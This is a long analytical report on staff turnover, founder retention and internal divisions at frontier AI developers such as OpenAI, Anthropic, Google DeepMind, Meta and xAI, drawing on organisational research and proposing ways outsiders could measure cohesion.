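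OpenAI said that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' copy of an NPR report. Assessors can ask to talk to more employees. Anthropic's agreement with METR also has limits. It excludes the design of the models, which the company considers especially likely to leak.

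By early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had also complained, writing that OpenAI was not giving his team the access it had promised. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the offer and trying to influence ongoing talks. Neither publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

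### Why managers listen, and when they stop

Researchers have this much influence mainly because very few people can do their work. Curi says the top researchers also won favourable vesting schedules when companies bid for them in 2025, so they have less to lose by offending a manager. The companies also let researchers post freely on X, where they celebrate results, insult competitors and argue about the AI race. A company that gains recruits and publicity from these posts will find it awkward to forbid the same people from criticising it.

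Coxon had influence without most of these advantages. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and owned no vested shares, and there is no sign that the company depended on him. People listened because he had worked at both companies and because colleagues who stayed confirmed part of what he wrote. He combined exit and voice by leaving and explaining his decision to millions of people.

Scarcity gives researchers leverage only as long as the company needs their particular work. Managers may find it easier to lose a safety researcher than someone who can train the next model, at least until regulators or customers start asking about safety. The developers also own the evidence. An employee can say in public that AI is dangerous, but to prove that a particular model is hard to monitor, she may need internal details that her contract forbids her to share. All three dismissals concerned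 the handling of information, whatever OpenAI's real motive was.

Threatening to join a competitor is also a weak threat from researchers who think every developer is moving too fast. A researcher unhappy with her pay may be satisfied at a rival, but Coxon had already tried two companies and thought neither was behaving responsibly.

### Does open dissent mean weak cohesion?

People can disagree openly with a company and still contribute to its cohesion, as Hubinger did. He said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most dangerous product and kept working there, apparently without penalty. Leaders who tolerate this must be fairly confident that the rest of the staff won't leave as Coxon did. Sharma also left, but Anthropic reported very few regrettable departures that year.

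Anthropic also risked less by tolerating Hubinger's warning than it might seem. The warning was close to what the company already said in public, and Amodei soon called for a slower pace himself. A harder test of that tolerance would be an employee publicly opposing something Anthropic's leaders were determined to do, such as raising money or releasing a particular model.

OpenAI faced more of that kind of opposition. Its staff criticised a political group that its president supported, and some objected to technical choices that could affect its competitive position. Until the end of September, OpenAI's leaders tolerated much of this, and Korbak praised them for it. Unlike the 2023 staff letter, the petition had only minority support at OpenAI, and it asked the whole industry to slow down, so it was not a revolt against one company's management.

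OpenAI maintains that its tolerance has not changed and that it punishes only the misuse of information. The three say the company changed what it tolerates without telling anyone. Either account could make the remaining staff more cautious, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did can't be sure how to avoid it. Wang worried that people would now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

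In his commentary on the firings, thezvi noticed that most outsiders who discussed them believed the three, while people still at OpenAI said nothing. They may have been frightened, or their lawyers may have advised them to keep quiet. Some may also have known what was in the investigation and agreed with the decision.

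## What the cases show about competition, growth and factions

OpenAI has two rows in this table because the crisis of 2023 and the later departures differed in almost every respect.

| Company | Main pressure | Speed of growth | Line of division | Form of the break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Rivals ready to hire its staff | Had reached about 770 staff | Four directors against the chief executive | A dismissal, then a mass threat to resign | Chief executive back after five days, most of the board replaced |
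| OpenAI, 2024–26 | Scarce chips and stronger rival models | Roughly tripled in a year | Research against products; safety researchers against management | Executive exits, closed teams, three dismissals | Repeated reorganisation, but a leading model |
| Anthropic | Bids for staff and a shortage of chips | More than fivefold in 21 months | Some researchers against the pace of development | Two public resignations | All seven founders still there |
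| Google DeepMind | Catching up with ChatGPT; bids for staff | About 27% a year in research and engineering | Open-ended research against Gemini products | Senior scientists left, some of them together | New leadership, models back near the top |
| Meta | Llama 4's poor reception | A core team of at most 200, hired within months | Newcomers against longer-serving staff | Job cuts, LeCun's exit, early departures among recruits | New models in about ten months |
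| xAI | Falling behind larger rivals | Headcount unknown; merged with X, then SpaceX | Probably Musk against his co-founders | All eleven co-founders left, eight of them in three months | A rebuild with outside hires and the purchase of Cursor |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Richer rivals' offers | More than fourfold, to about 130 | Murati against her technology chief | A dismissal and a group exit to OpenAI | Still releasing models, well behind the leaders |

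All six companies were under heavy competitive pressure, but xAI lost every co-founder except Musk and Anthropic lost none. Six companies are too few for statistical analysis, and the ones journalists follow most closely will tend to look the most troubled. Research on ordinary firms uses much larger samples, so it gives some idea of how competition, growth and internal divisions usually affect a company.

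### Competition and the concentration of control

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations all react to threats in much the same way. They take in less information, from fewer sources, and a smaller group at the top makes the decisions. Both changes push an organisation back towards what it already knows how to do. Staw and his colleagues based this argument on a review of earlier work, including laboratory experiments on stress, not on new data from companies. They also considered whether the reaction could be useful. It plausibly is when the threat is familiar, because the old response may then be the right one.

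Control moved upwards at several AI developers after a rival got ahead. Google merged its two research groups within months of ChatGPT's release, and Meta put its AI work under Alexandr Wang two months after Llama 4 came out. At OpenAI, Greg Brockman took over products as well as computing infrastructure in the spring after Google released Gemini 3, although that was partly because Fidji Simo was ill. xAI is a poor example of this shift, since Musk seems to have run it tightly from the start.

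The evidence that threatened developers fall back on old habits is more mixed. A Google engineer said the company was so preoccupied with search and chat in 2025 that it neglected coding, and OpenAI's chief scientist preferred the existing design of language models to Jerry Tworek's alternative. But OpenAI and Meta also departed from their old habits under pressure. OpenAI responded to rival coding tools by building Codex in seven weeks, and Meta responded to the failure of Llama 4 by bringing in an outsider and replacing the whole model family.

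Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a threat. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the idea to a company cutting jobs, describe a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people expect harm to their vital interests. A mass layoff clearly qualifies. A competitor's better model might too, but AI developers face one every few months, and they can't be getting more rigid all the time. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of the research since 1981, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) still ask for work on which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

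The thesis is more useful for thinking about warnings. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face, but the executives' attention was on the release date. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a conference paper about emergencies, suggests that organisations can counter this tendency with methods such as crew resource management, which trains airline crews to speak up and captains to listen. An AI developer might similarly let testers stop a test until a named executive has answered their concern.

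None of this research directly concerns whether people leave. Centralisation can cause departures, because people who lose their say in decisions have less reason to stay, as Yann LeCun's remarks about taking orders suggest. It can also end a dispute that would otherwise have continued. Competition can break up a team more directly through job offers from rivals, which fit the departures from Thinking Machines Lab and the loss of Gemini specialists at Google DeepMind fairly well. But Anthropic's staff received such offers too, and nearly all of them stayed. Competition gives unhappy employees other places to work, but it doesn't explain why one company has so many more of them than another.

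### Growth and the people who have to absorb it

Growth can put a company under stress even when its rivals are doing nothing. *Managerial autism* (Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) studied threat rigidity in Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010. The stress in these firms came largely from inside and was often positive.

The economist Edith Penrose explained in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) what limits how fast a company can grow well. A company's managers need experience of working together there, which it cannot hire from outside. New managers acquire this experience from existing ones, who have less time for their own work while they teach. A company that hires faster than its experienced managers can absorb people will run less efficiently until they catch up.

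The ratio of newcomers to earlier employees does not by itself explain how much trouble a company had. OpenAI had about two newcomers for every earlier employee after the year in which its staff tripled. Anthropic had more than four for every employee who had been there 21 months before. DeepMind grew 27% a year, or roughly one extra person for every four, yet it lost far more of its leaders than Anthropic did.

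Penrose's argument, though, was about how well a company expands, not whether its leaders stay. OpenAI's half-dozen libraries for managing queues are the sort of waste she would have expected. Her argument may also help explain why Anthropic coped. All seven founders were still there to absorb the new people, while OpenAI lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer in a year when its staff was multiplying. Losing experienced leaders is probably more harmful during rapid growth than at any other time.

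Another common argument against growth is that the number of possible pairs of colleagues increases faster than the number of employees. A company with *n* employees has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 people and 4,498,500 for 3,000. Tripling the staff therefore multiplies the pairs by about nine. If every pair had to coordinate, each person would have about three times as much coordinating to do.

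When a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 employees, the number of possible pairs grows about ninefold, but most pairs never need to talk to each other. Companies form teams and appoint managers so that an engineer can ignore almost everyone else. In a strict hierarchy where people deal only with their own boss, the number of links only triples, from 999 to 2,999. Real companies fall somewhere between these two extremes. They move closer to ninefold growth when many teams depend on the same scarce resource, such as chips, because any team's request then affects all the others. Growth therefore adds more coordination work at a developer that is short of computing power than at one with plenty.

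### What changed at the firms in "Labor Pains"

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) give the best evidence that growth may matter less than what a company changes as it grows. They studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley, 101 of which supplied usable figures on staff turnover between 1991 and 1995. They asked a founder of each firm what kind of organisation he or she had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. They coded the answers by what was supposed to keep staff at the firm, how managers would control the work, and what the firm looked for in recruits.

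Most of the coherent answers fell into five models. In a "commitment" firm, people stay because they are attached to the company, colleagues keep each other in line, and recruiters look for cultural fit. A "star" firm picks elite people for their long-term potential, gives them interesting work and trusts their professional judgement. An "engineering" firm hires for specific skills and relies on challenging work and peer pressure. A bureaucracy relies on formal procedures, and in an autocracy people work for money under the boss's direct supervision.

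Turnover averaged about 13% a year and was higher at firms that had changed more of the three features. The article reports a difference of 3.92 percentage points between a firm that changed none of them and one that changed all three, but this seems to be a mistake. Baron and colleagues analysed the square root of turnover, and the 3.92 comes from squaring the effect of the change without first adding the constant. With the constant from their footnote, the difference is about 14 points, which is more than the average turnover rate.

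Firms that replaced their chief executive had higher turnover too, but most of that effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for changes in the model. Growth in headcount raised turnover only in some versions of the analysis, which counts against the claim that growth itself causes turnover.

The departures seem to have come mainly from longer-serving staff. For each feature that a firm had changed, the share of its employees with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the firm's age and size. Baron and colleagues call this "old guard disenchantment". They couldn't date the changes, so some firms may have changed their model because people were leaving. They thought this unlikely, partly because firms worried about turnover would probably have avoided the changes associated with the most departures, and partly because none of their interviewees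 described such a decision.

This kind of disenchantment is easy to recognise at DeepMind, where an engineer complained that people who thought they had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google. Calvin French-Owen found a similar gap at OpenAI between long-serving staff and newer leaders. Anthropic's hiring for cultural fit is close to the commitment model, which the company seems to have kept. xAI looks more like an autocracy. The autocracies in the sample that never changed still lost many staff, but there were only two of them.

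This seems to fit the AI developers well, but the fit may reflect hindsight, because anyone who labels them now already knows who left. Baron and colleagues based their labels on what founders and chief executives had told them. Their firms were also much smaller. Half of the yearly observations came from firms with about 40 employees or fewer, and the largest firm had around 1,660. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't fit the pattern, since it split within a year of its launch without any known change of organizational model.

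A later study, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), examined the survival, stock-market listings and valuations of young Silicon Valley firms. It compared changes to the employment model with the replacement of a founding chief executive by an outsider. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), changing the model was more disruptive, and a new leader alone did not significantly raise the risk of failure. If that also holds at OpenAI, Sam Altman's five-day absence may have mattered less to staff than the slower change from a research lab to a company that ranks its work by revenue.

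The same research gives Anthropic a reason to worry. The founders' special share protects their control, but it doesn't oblige them to preserve the kind of company people joined. In "Labor Pains", changes of organizational model seemed to increase turnover more when the first chief executive was still in charge, although this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Baron and colleagues suspected that employees resent a broken understanding more when the person who made it is still there to remind them of it.

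Buying a company is another way to grow quickly. Kim (2020) used US census data to compare people who joined a firm because it bought their start-up with the firm's regular hires. The acquired employees left more often. Kim argues that because most of them never chose their new employer, more of them end up somewhere that doesn't suit them. Meta's short-lived arrangement with the Virtue AI team is consistent with this, but its founders presumably had a choice. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor will be a better test. Kim also found that firms that make many acquisitions, as Meta has, learn to keep more of the people they acquire.

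### Faultlines inside a team

In 1998 Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea of a "faultline", a line along which a group could split because several differences between its members coincide. If a team has four long-serving researchers in London and four new product managers in California, almost any argument will divide the same people. If each office instead has two researchers and two product managers, and some people in each role are new, an argument about products will put people on the same side who disagree about something else.

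A faultline is dormant when members differ but don't think of the group as two camps, and becomes active once they do. Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature*, combined 168 studies covering 24,953 teams. Teams with dormant faultlines had more conflict, but the faultlines had no direct relationship with team performance or member satisfaction. Faultlines did harm when they became active. Once the analysis accounted for activation, dormant faultlines were associated with more thorough discussion of information, perhaps because people from different backgrounds know different things.

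This replaces an earlier meta-analysis on the same subject by two of the researchers, Thatcher and Patel. They withdrew it because they found errors that might have affected its conclusions, as Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing* reported.

Meta had a very clear faultline between TBD Lab and FAIR. The people in TBD Lab were mostly new, had very large pay packages and worked on the main models, while those at FAIR had mostly been there longer and worked on long-term research. When Meta cut about 600 jobs but exempted TBD Lab, both groups had good reason to notice the division.

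At Google DeepMind, the obvious faultline was between the old DeepMind and Google Brain. But scientists left from both sides, so staff seem mostly not to have split along it over three years, even under a lot of pressure.

A list of a board's members can be a poor guide to how it will split. OpenAI's board in 2023 had three directors who worked at the company and three who didn't. It voted four to two, rather than tying, because Ilya Sutskever, an employee, sided with the outside directors. Thatcher and colleagues also found that dormant faultlines were associated with worse performance in laboratory studies and among teams other than boards and top management. This gives little reason to expect a board or a group of founders to fail merely because its members fall into two types. All of these studies are about teams, so they offer little evidence about a division between hundreds of people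 at a company of several thousand.

Hardly any of the breaks involved a faction in the full sense. The London staff who tried to form a union and the OpenAI researchers who campaigned over safety came closest. This may be because leaving is easy. A faction takes months to organise, and a senior researcher who is losing an argument can find another job or get funding for a start-up much sooner. Many researchers who shared grievances left together instead of staying to fight.

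### When departures spread

Some departures may cause others. *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) presents evidence for this from a hospitality company that ran golf courses, clubs and resorts, and from a bank with 45 branches. The researchers collected usable survey answers from 8,663 people at the hospitality company and 234 at the bank, then recorded who quit over the next 18 months at the first and two years at the second.

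Felps and colleagues studied how "embedded" people were in their jobs, meaning how well the job and the place suited them, how many ties they had there, and how much they would give up by leaving. Employees whose colleagues were more embedded were less likely to quit, even after allowing for how embedded they were themselves. An increase of one standard deviation in the colleagues' score lowered the estimated chance of quitting in a given year from 15.4% to 8.5% at the hospitality company and from 12.9% to 4.2% at the bank. At the bank, they also measured how much people were looking for other jobs. When people's colleagues update their CVs and go to interviews, leaving starts to look normal. Allowing for colleagues' job searches weakened the link between colleagues' embeddedness and quitting by about a third, and what remained was no longer statistically significant.

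The bank result rests on only 60 people who quit. Felps and colleagues also didn't observe what employees saw or heard their colleagues do, and they didn't measure the quality of leadership, though poor leadership could make a whole branch want to leave at once. A later review, *The turnover contagion process*, nevertheless says there is abundant evidence that turnover leads to more turnover.

Departures could easily be more contagious among AI researchers than among bank clerks. Researchers announce their exits on X, and those who leave can often offer former colleagues jobs. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed John Jumper from DeepMind to Anthropic soon after he left, which looks like contagion. The eight founders' exits from xAI in early 2026 are weaker evidence, because the SpaceX merger and Musk's rebuild affected all eight at the same time. They might have left in the same three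 months without discussing it.

The study also suggests a risk for Anthropic that its 1% figure for regrettable attrition doesn't capture. People who leave give up their unvested shares, so the shares embed staff in much the way Felps and colleagues described. In 2027 this incentive to stay will weaken for thousands of people at about the same time, so each of them will have less to lose by leaving and will work beside colleagues in the same position. In the study, the colleagues' situation mattered roughly as much as the employee's own. If the same is true at Anthropic, departures could rise faster than employees' answers about their own plans would suggest.

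### OpenAI's turmoil and its leading model

OpenAI had the most visible turmoil of the six companies but also the highest-scoring model, contrary to what this research would suggest. In September 2026 its GPT-6 Astra led the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many tests into one score. Astra had 167 points and Anthropic's model had 165. This lead is too small to be evidence that turmoil helps. But the result challenges the view that cohesion is essential for building good models, because Anthropic kept all its founders and still wasn't clearly ahead.

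One possible answer is that the damage takes time to appear. Koray Kavukcuoglu said that Google's recovery in November 2026 came from investments made six or seven months earlier. If OpenAI works at a similar speed, the important decisions about Astra came before most of that year's departures. "Labor Pains", by Baron and colleagues, examines a longer delay, comparing turnover at 54 firms with revenue two years later. On its figures, a firm with revenue of about $16 million would have ended up with roughly $3 million less if its turnover had been ten points higher.

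Even allowing for a delay, if losing staff had seriously harmed OpenAI's models, some of the harm should have been visible when Astra came out. Sutskever and Mira Murati had been gone for about two years by then, and the company's safety and research teams had been losing people throughout. Harm could still appear later if OpenAI rejected ideas it should have pursued. Nobody will know whether Tworek's work on continual learning was worth the chips it needed until he or someone else makes it succeed.

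It also matters who left. Many of the executives who left OpenAI in 2026 had run sales, operations, products or data centres, while Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who led research, stayed. A company can probably lose several heads of revenue without much effect on its next model, as long as the people who know how to train models remain. OpenAI also had the money to replace the people who left. DeepMind lost some of its most famous scientists and was back near the top within months, which counts against the idea that particular scientists are indispensable.

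Success may cause some of the turmoil, since rivals bid hardest for the staff of whichever company is doing well. That would weaken any simple relationship between departures and model quality. Chips and money also matter a great deal, so Thinking Machines Lab might have fallen behind even if all its founders had stayed.

A more worrying possibility is that coordination fails first in decisions about safety and policy. A team that trains a model gets quick, public feedback from test scores, so everyone can see when something has gone wrong and who needs to fix it. Safety work often has no such score, its benefits may come years later, and it needs cooperation from people whose main job is to release the product. A company in turmoil could therefore keep producing excellent models while it quietly stopped keeping its safety promises.

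Several examples from OpenAI fit this pattern. Its superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it was counting on, and the company dissolved it within a year. The three dismissed researchers say that outside evaluators got much less access than Altman had promised, though OpenAI expects those relationships to deepen. But OpenAI slowed down a model in August because of its hacking abilities, so it could still act on a serious enough safety concern.

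Some of these examples may not be failures of coordination. If OpenAI's leaders agreed that speed mattered more, and everyone carried out that decision, the company coordinated well on a priority that its critics dislike. Google showed no sign of confusion when it dropped its pledge on AI weapons in 2025. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack looks more like a real failure. By the dismissed researchers' account, OpenAI was still working out its rules while Tomek Korbak was dealing with METR. If they are right, the company had given him a job that depended on decisions its managers hadn't yet made.

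## How cohesion could be measured

Cohesion means that people stay and keep supporting common decisions. With patience, outsiders can count the people who leave a frontier developer. Support for decisions is much harder for them to observe, because most of the evidence is in internal records and people's heads. They can still learn something from turnover, how groups split off, and what happens to decisions after leaders announce them. Staff surveys and open letters fill some of the gaps.

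### Attrition and retention

The attrition rate is the share of staff who leave in a year. A company can calculate it from its payroll, but outsiders struggle to establish even the number of staff. In August 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) put Anthropic's workforce at more than 2,500. The company's filing gave about 5,300 for the end of September. If 100 people had left, the rate would have been 4% on the lower figure and under 2% on the higher one.

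Fast hiring also lowers the attrition rate if a company divides its departures by its headcount at the end of the year. Someone hired in October has had only three months to quit but counts as a full member of staff in December. The retention rate avoids this problem because it follows one group of hires for a set period, often two years, but it can't be calculated until that period ends.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, published the best-known retention figures for AI developers. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic. After two years, Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

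People write their own LinkedIn profiles and don't always update them. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new. It counted Meta as a whole because Meta's AI staff have no separate company page, so the 64% includes people who worked on Instagram or in sales. Meta also cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, which must have removed some of that group. A retention rate doesn't distinguish people who quit from people who lost their jobs.

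SignalFire didn't publish the size of each group, and Anthropic's was probably small. Anthropic's staff grew from 85 to 300 in one year, apparently 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information, so SignalFire may have followed only about 100 people there. In a group of 100, two more departures would have put Anthropic level with DeepMind. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more convincing.

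SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Part of this reflects size, since a large company has more people to lose. OpenAI had about 770 staff in late 2023, when Anthropic had about 300, so if SignalFire simply counted moves, the eight-to-one ratio falls to roughly three to one per employee, which still clearly favours Anthropic.

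Some practices keep turnover low without making anybody more willing to stay. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra equity, to people Ilya Sutskever's new company wanted to hire. If a researcher waiting out DeepMind's non-compete terms still lists DeepMind as her employer, her exit can stay hidden for up to a year.

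No newer retention figures for the developers seem to be public. SignalFire (2026) reports attrition of about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta. These rates are a useful baseline because AI developers are hiring more salespeople as they grow. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce in a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If technical staff left at 9% a year and everybody else at 13%, that change would raise overall attrition by only 0.2 percentage points, so a shift of that size could not explain a five-point jump in a company's attrition.

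### How many people arrive for each one who leaves

Zeki Data, the firm that tracked DeepMind's staff losses, also compares hires with departures. Its August 2026 sample covers 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. These ratios are apparently for 2025. DeepMind's ratio was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

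Zeki uses public information, so it may miss some people. It also excludes managers, executives and non-technical staff, so most of OpenAI's senior departures in 2026 would not appear in its figures.

A high ratio can result from few departures or from a lot of hiring. Suppose a developer loses a share *a* of its staff in a year and still grows by a share *g*. It must have replaced everyone who left and then hired the extra people, so its arrivals-to-departures ratio is

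*r* = (*g* + *a*)/*a*, which rearranges to *a* = *g*/(*r* − 1).

Two developers with the same attrition rate of 10% can have very different ratios of hires to departures. One that grows by 150% has a ratio of 16, while one that grows by 20% has a ratio of 3.

The formula can also turn Zeki's ratios into rough attrition rates for the three companies whose growth rates Zeki gives. SignalFire's figures need a different conversion because they measure the share of hires who remain after two years. If that share is *s* and the risk of leaving is the same in both years, the yearly exit rate is 1 − √*s*. For Anthropic, *s* is 0.80 and its square root is about 0.89, so about 11% left each year.

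| Developer | Yearly growth (Zeki) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Implied attrition | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Implied yearly exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 7% | 80% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 21% | 67% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 | 27% | 78% | 12% |
| Meta | Not given | 3 | Unknown | 64% | 20% |

The two sources broadly agree about Anthropic and OpenAI but differ widely on DeepMind. The 27% figure is probably too high, because it combines average growth since 2022 with a ratio from a single recent quarter. If DeepMind's growth had slowed to 10% a year by that quarter, the same ratio would imply attrition of only 10%. This mismatch also affects the figures for the other two companies, though less severely. SignalFire's estimate may be too low, because it follows people hired by early 2023 and misses the departures of 2026. DeepMind's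 true rate in 2026 could easily lie between the two.

The formula divides departures by the number of staff at the start of the year. Dividing by average headcount instead would lower the estimates to about 4% for Anthropic, 14% for OpenAI and 24% for DeepMind, but would not change their order.

DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind once boasted that nobody ever left. But Google merged its Brain group into DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023, so the starting figure was inflated if Zeki counted Brain's researchers as arrivals. A fall in hiring would also lower the ratio, even if nobody became more eager to leave.

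Meta's measured ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on the choice of sample. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports SignalFire's finding that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left over the previous year. Zeki's ratio for 2025 was 3. At the same growth rate, a ratio of 2 implies twice the attrition of a ratio of 3. Semafor also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still too small and too young for anyone to assess their retention easily.

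Median tenure, the length of service that half of employees exceed, is even less informative to outsiders. The investor Paul Kedrosky put it at about nine months for Anthropic and argued that so many recent hires could strain a company with a mission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Anthropic's workforce had doubled every eight months or so since the end of 2024. At that pace, median tenure would be only about eight months even if nobody had left. Kedrosky may be right about the strain, but his estimate is not evidence that people are leaving.

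### Founders and the authors of famous papers

Company-wide retention figures give a new recruiter and a chief scientist the same weight. Founder survival, the share of founders still at the company, focuses on people whose exit would matter most. Anyone can check it from news reports and securities filings.

Anthropic's retention of all seven founders for 5.75 years is hard to attribute to luck. If each founder had a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that a given founder would still be there is 0.85^5.75, or about 39%. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all seven would still be there is 0.39^7, or about 0.1%. At a yearly risk of 5%, that chance rises to 13%. The founders' real risk of leaving was therefore probably well below 15% a year.

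The calculation can't show why their risk was so low, and the assumption that founders leave independently is wrong. Founders are friends, work for the same boss and react to the same events, which makes it more likely that they all stay and also that they all leave. xAI is the clearest example. It had lost only three of its eleven co-founders by the end of 2025, or about 11% a year. If the remaining eight had left independently at that rate, the chance of them all leaving within the same three months would have been less than one in a trillion. All eight did, so anyone relying on founder survival in December 2025 would have had no warning.

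Outsiders can also track how many of an important paper's authors stay at the company. DeepMind lost about 11% of its remaining AlphaFold2 authors a year. TechRepublic reported in 2025 that only three of the original Llama paper's 14 authors were still at Meta, little more than two years after it came out, which is a loss of roughly half the remaining authors each year. Two of the 14 had helped to found a competitor, Mistral.

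This measure ignores what work the authors were still doing at the company. A developer may lose half of a famous team after the work is finished and still have plenty of people who can do the next project. It may also keep the whole team but move them to jobs they dislike. Analysts also tend to choose papers whose authors they already know have left, which biases the result toward departures. Some people also leave more than once. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the "T" in ChatGPT according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), left Google, came back and left again.

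### People who leave together

If three people leave one team for the same employer within a few weeks, they probably talked to each other first, or at least had the same reason. Group exits can therefore reveal a split that doesn't show up in the attrition rate.

Some departures that look like group moves are coincidences, because there are few large employers. If three people leaving DeepMind chose independently, with the probabilities of 25%, 21% and 14% that Zeki's data give for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, the chance that all three would pick the same one of these companies would be about 3%. A single trio leaving a small team for the same company therefore suggests they coordinated, but a lab that loses hundreds of people a year will have some trios by chance.

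Journalists report the moves of famous people and miss most of the others, so counts based on press reports vary a lot. For example, two machine-written reports from Keenable, an automated research tool, cover nearly the same period but give very different totals. *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* lists 27 moves between AI labs from January 2025 to late August 2026, while *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* lists 51. Neither count is reliable enough to cite as a fact about the industry.

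Rival ventures are easier to count, because they need publicity to raise money and recruit. An analyst could record how many founders and early staff came from one developer. Mira Murati had hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines Lab, according to Reuters sources cited by Nolan. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan in 2026 that unusually many people were leaving DeepMind to start companies, "bringing some of their friends with them".

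However, the number of such ventures also depends on how easily founders can raise money. David Silver's start-up raised $1.1 billion in its first round, and funding on that scale could tempt scientists to leave even if they have no quarrel with their employer. Google even invested in the company that Jeff Dean and his colleagues left to found. A venture is stronger evidence of a split when its founders had argued with their bosses beforehand, as Anthropic's had.

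Co-authorship could reveal a division before anybody leaves. An analyst treats each researcher as a point, links people who have written a paper together, and looks for clusters with many links inside them and few between them. One common measure is the E–I index, (*E* − *I*)/(*E* + *I*), where *E* is the number of links between two groups and *I* is the number within them. It runs from −1, when all links are within the groups, to +1, when all are between them.

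Suppose two merged groups of equal size have 400 links within them and 100 between them, which gives an index of −0.6. If two years later they have 250 of each, the index is 0, roughly what random mixing would produce. Calculating the index for the former Brain and DeepMind staff would show whether the merger led them to work together. The study would need only public papers and a list of who came from which group.

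The developers now publish much less of their important work, so the clusters may mainly reflect which teams still have permission to publish. Papers also appear months after the collaboration. Reports on large models can have more than 1,000 authors, which would link nearly everyone to everyone else. Analysts can correct for this by giving much less weight to links from long author lists.

### What happens to decisions

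A company can retain nearly all its staff and still fail to make decisions. Tracking decisions helps measure coordination and the part of cohesion that concerns support for decisions.

The most obvious thing to count is reorganisations per year, but comparing companies would require a consistent rule, such as counting only changes that give at least 5% of staff a new senior executive. Even then, one large reorganisation that settles a dispute may do more good than leaving the dispute alone for several years. Repeated changes to the same part of the company are more worrying, because they suggest that the previous change didn't work or that somebody powerful never accepted it.

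How long teams last is a more precise measure. OpenAI's superalignment team lasted about ten months, its mission alignment team less than a year and a half, and its latest robotics team 166 days. This list exaggerates the problem because teams that continue don't make the news. The fair method is to list every team the company formed in a given year and calculate the share that still existed 12 months later. Only the company has the full list, though outsiders could do this for publicly announced teams. They would need a rule for disputed cases such as the preparedness team, which OpenAI says it never disbanded.

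Reversals are decisions that a company undoes within, say, a year. OpenAI announced an "adult mode" and then dropped it, and it reinstated a chief executive within five days of firing him. But a company that never reverses a decision probably isn't learning, so an analyst should ask what changed between the decision and its reversal. A reversal after new test results may be good judgement, while one made on the same facts under a different executive looks more like a factional win.

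Broken internal commitments are the best indicator for safety. OpenAI's promise of computing power to the superalignment team had no public schedule, so nobody outside the company could tell in the first year whether it was late. A company could keep a register of who made each promise, how much they promised and by when. An outside auditor could then mark each promise as kept, late, changed openly or dropped. Managers might respond by making vaguer promises.

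Unfilled posts can show that a company can't agree on an appointment or that good candidates don't want the job. The total number of vacancies is useless for this purpose. The Free Press Journal reports more than 600 open roles at Anthropic, but the company has recently been adding more than 400 people a month, so that is only about six weeks of hiring. Better measures are how long senior posts stay empty after somebody leaves and how often they change hands, since three holders in two years is a bad sign even if the post was never vacant.

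### Asking the staff, and reading what they sign

Surveys are the only one of these indicators that can measure whether people who lost an argument are willing to help carry out the decision. Developers already have the means to run them. Financial Express describes an Anthropic Institute report that combined employee surveys with internal employment records to examine how AI is changing work at Anthropic. The same records could show whether teams with low trust in their leaders later lose more people. Felps and colleagues similarly linked survey answers to later resignations.

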